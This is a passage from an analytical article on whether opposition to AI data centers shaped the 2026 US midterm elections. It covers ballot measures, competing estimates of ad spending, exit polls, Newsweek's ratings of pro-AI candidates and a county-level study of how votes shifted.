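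Ballotpedia counted five full bans, 12 partial bans and three moratoriums on data centers that voters approved on November 3, but only one approved measure that required financial guarantees from developers. These results don't fit very well with a Washington Post editorial, quoted in The Week's *Data centers* (2026), which argued that voters were "demanding better terms", not rejecting data centers. However, many of the partial bans still allow smaller data centers.

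These towns are not a random sample of the country, because the votes mostly took place where opponents were already organized. Of the 38 measures scheduled as of September, 31 got on the ballot through residents' petitions. Only about 260,000 people voted on the measures. Still, a 73 percent majority is hard to reach without a lot of Republicans. In Ohio, where Brown won by only about five points, many people presumably voted both to restrict data centers and to keep Husted, the Republican, in the Senate.

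### What campaigns spent

Estimates of spending on advertising about data centers range from $45 million to more than $380 million. Much of the difference comes from when the estimates were published. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported $45 million in spending from January to early September. The AP reported the higher figure after the election, for television advertisements by "campaigns large and small". Both use data from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising.

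Another estimate, also based on AdImpact data, falls between these figures. A memo from Climate Power, the environmental group that backs Democrats, put spending at $311 million in 137 races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Democrats accounted for $234 million of this and Republicans for $71 million. The AP also found that Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. The AP's total may be higher because it includes smaller races or because the memo counted only advertisements that mentioned AI data centers.

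Newsweek reported $140 million, but it counted only anti-data center advertising by Democratic campaigns and their allies. The AP's $380 million also includes Republican advertisements and any that merely mentioned data centers. An advertisement about grocery prices with one line on data centers could count in full, so the AP's total overstates what campaigns spent on the issue itself. Newsweek may also have used older data, since it published its figure the day after the election.

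AI companies' allies spent money too, without much success. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona. Ruddock cites a DeSmog analysis that found a pro-AI group spent at least $2.54 million on television. The group was apparently Build American AI, a Leading the Future affiliate that was active in Ohio. Graham received $4.5 million in AI money and lost. Slade and colleagues report that Elon Musk put $224 million into Texas elections and that both of his preferred candidates lost. But Musk has many other political interests, so most of that can't be counted as spending on data centers.

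It is not clear that attacking data centers worked either. Before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an analysis posted on social media that found Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue did less to set Democrats apart.

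A simpler explanation is that campaigns advertise most in close races, where Democrats usually do worse than in safe seats. The Tech Oversight Project, run by former Democratic staffers, found messages about holding technology companies accountable in 74 percent of the House seats that Democrats were trying to flip, according to Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026). A fair test would compare similar districts, or show the advertisement to a randomly chosen group of voters and not to others.

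### Did supporters of the industry lose more often?

Newsweek reported that the members of Congress with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose. It rated members on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by November 4 were boosters.

Newsweek wrote that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. It seems to have reached 60 by adding Graham, whom it included because of her AI donations, not her score. The two boosters it names are Husted and Ashley Hinson of Iowa, but Hinson was a House member running for the Senate. If those are the two it counted, only one of the five defeated senators was a booster.

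Newsweek's House figure is arithmetically correct, but it needs to be compared with the percentage of all House Republicans who were boosters, which the article doesn't give. Nearly everyone who loses a seat in a Democratic wave is a Republican, and Republicans as a group are much friendlier to data centers than Democrats are. If 80 percent of House Republicans were boosters, 15 picked at random would include 13 or more boosters about 40 percent of the time. If only 60 percent were boosters, that would happen just 3 percent of the time, and Newsweek's result would be quite striking.

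The comparison should also be between boosters and skeptics in the same party who held similar seats, such as those Trump had won by less than five points. Members from closely divided districts lose more often whatever their views. Newsweek's losers include Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey and Scott Perry of Pennsylvania, who were all obvious targets in a good year for Democrats. If boosters lost more often than skeptics in similar seats, or by larger margins, their record on AI might be part of the reason.

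The booster label also covers politicians with very different records. Two of the 13 defeated boosters had sponsored bills to restrain the industry. Gabe Evans of Colorado introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act, and Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania sponsored a bill to protect towns from developers' lawsuits.

Others overstated Newsweek's finding when they repeated it. The original article mostly discusses support for AI in general, and data centers were only one of the five subjects it scored. A week later, Edwards (2026) wrote in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, also in Newsweek, that the strongest supporters of data center development had been the most likely to lose. The early count of 15 losers doesn't support that, especially since Democrats went on to gain more than 40 seats.

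### What voters said

Voters gave very different answers depending on how pollsters asked about data centers. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. About a quarter of voters in an AP survey called AI data centers "crucial". But only 3 percent named them the most important issue in an October survey by TrueDot.ai, where they ranked 14th out of 15 issues.

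These results are compatible because people can call many issues a major factor but can name only one as their top issue, and most name something that affects them more directly. In the NBC poll, 90 percent said government corruption was a crucial or major factor, and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living. The AP concluded that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters.

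TrueDot split its sample at random to test the effect of wording. It asked half the voters how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether the positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and would have welcomed a low number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. Many of the 33 percent were probably Democrats who would have voted for their party anyway.

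Most opponents of local data centers voted for Democrats in 2026, but this doesn't show that opposition benefited Democrats, because Democrats were more likely to be opponents in the first place. In the CBS News exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. The Republicans who opposed one still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) nonetheless concludes from opponents' votes that opposition benefited Democrats.

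Democrats may have gained more trust on the issue during the fall. In a Hart Research exit poll of battleground districts, cited in the Climate Power memo, they had a 21-point advantage on data centers, up from a tie in August. Hundreds of millions of dollars in advertising could have had that effect. But Climate Power had urged Democrats to campaign on data centers and wanted to show that its advice had worked. People who have just voted for a party also tend to say they trust it on most issues.

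### Counties with a project nearby

The most useful evidence is a study of election returns by Humans First, a conservative AI safety group. According to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026), the group compared 1,540 counties in 16 states. Counties with large data centers shifted 2.2 points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same states. The group found this pattern in 25 of the 27 governor and Senate races it examined.

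That gap could have other causes. Developers tend to build data centers in places with growing populations and good power lines, which may have been moving toward Democrats anyway. So the group also looked at counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points and where developers had proposed a project but not built it. After it adjusted for past votes, recent voting trends, population, race and whether a county was rural, the gap was 1.1 points. The group says this is an association and doesn't prove that data centers made Republicans lose votes.

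An effect of a point or two is plausible and could decide a very close race, but it is too small to explain Brown's win in Ohio by about five points. If half of a state's voters lived in counties with data centers, and the data centers caused the full 2.2 points, the statewide result would move by 1.1 points.

The study could also miss part of the effect, because it measures only how much more the host counties moved than their neighbors. If television advertisements or higher electricity bills turned people against Republicans across a whole state, host and non-host counties would have moved together, and the comparison would not show that shift.

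It found that in the strongly Republican counties with large data centers, the Republican vote fell by an extra 1.1 percent, while the Democratic vote did not change significantly. This suggests that some Republicans stayed home or left a race blank, and that few switched parties. That matters for The Nation's thesis because Democrats can win elections when Republicans don't vote, but those Republicans haven't joined a Democratic coalition.

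### Lessons for 2028 candidates

Voters probably won't punish a Democrat for opposing data centers in a general election. Hinojosa, Bottoms and Brown all won in states that Trump had carried, although some strategists had feared that calling for a halt would make the party look hostile to growth. But all three won in a landslide, when a candidate can survive an unpopular position, so 2026 is a weak test of the risk.

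Democrats won with both Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium and Shapiro's conditions, and Crowley won a Democratic primary while he still opposed a moratorium, so the results don't show that a moratorium wins more votes than conditions. The results also don't show that Khanna's right to refuse would win over Republicans who dislike data centers, since those voters can reject a project through a ballot measure and still vote for their own party.

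Republican primaries may be a better guide to how much these voters care, because party loyalty doesn't affect the choice between candidates. In August, Chuck Gray won the primary for Wyoming's open House seat after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, Axios reported. In a county race around Festus, Missouri, where residents are fighting a $6 billion project, a Republican who criticized how officials had communicated about it beat several who had taken no public position. A few races can't establish a trend, but they suggest that a Republican presidential candidate could use the issue too, particularly once Trump no longer leads the party.

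By 2028 Democrats will also have a record to defend. The energy data firm Cleanview estimates that Hinojosa's promised pause could affect up to 88,400 MW of planned projects. Georgia's new commissioners will have to rule on what utilities charge. In Ohio and Pennsylvania, PJM's auctions have already set high prices for capacity through May 2029, so Democratic governors there may face voters whose bills are still high after two years of tougher rules.
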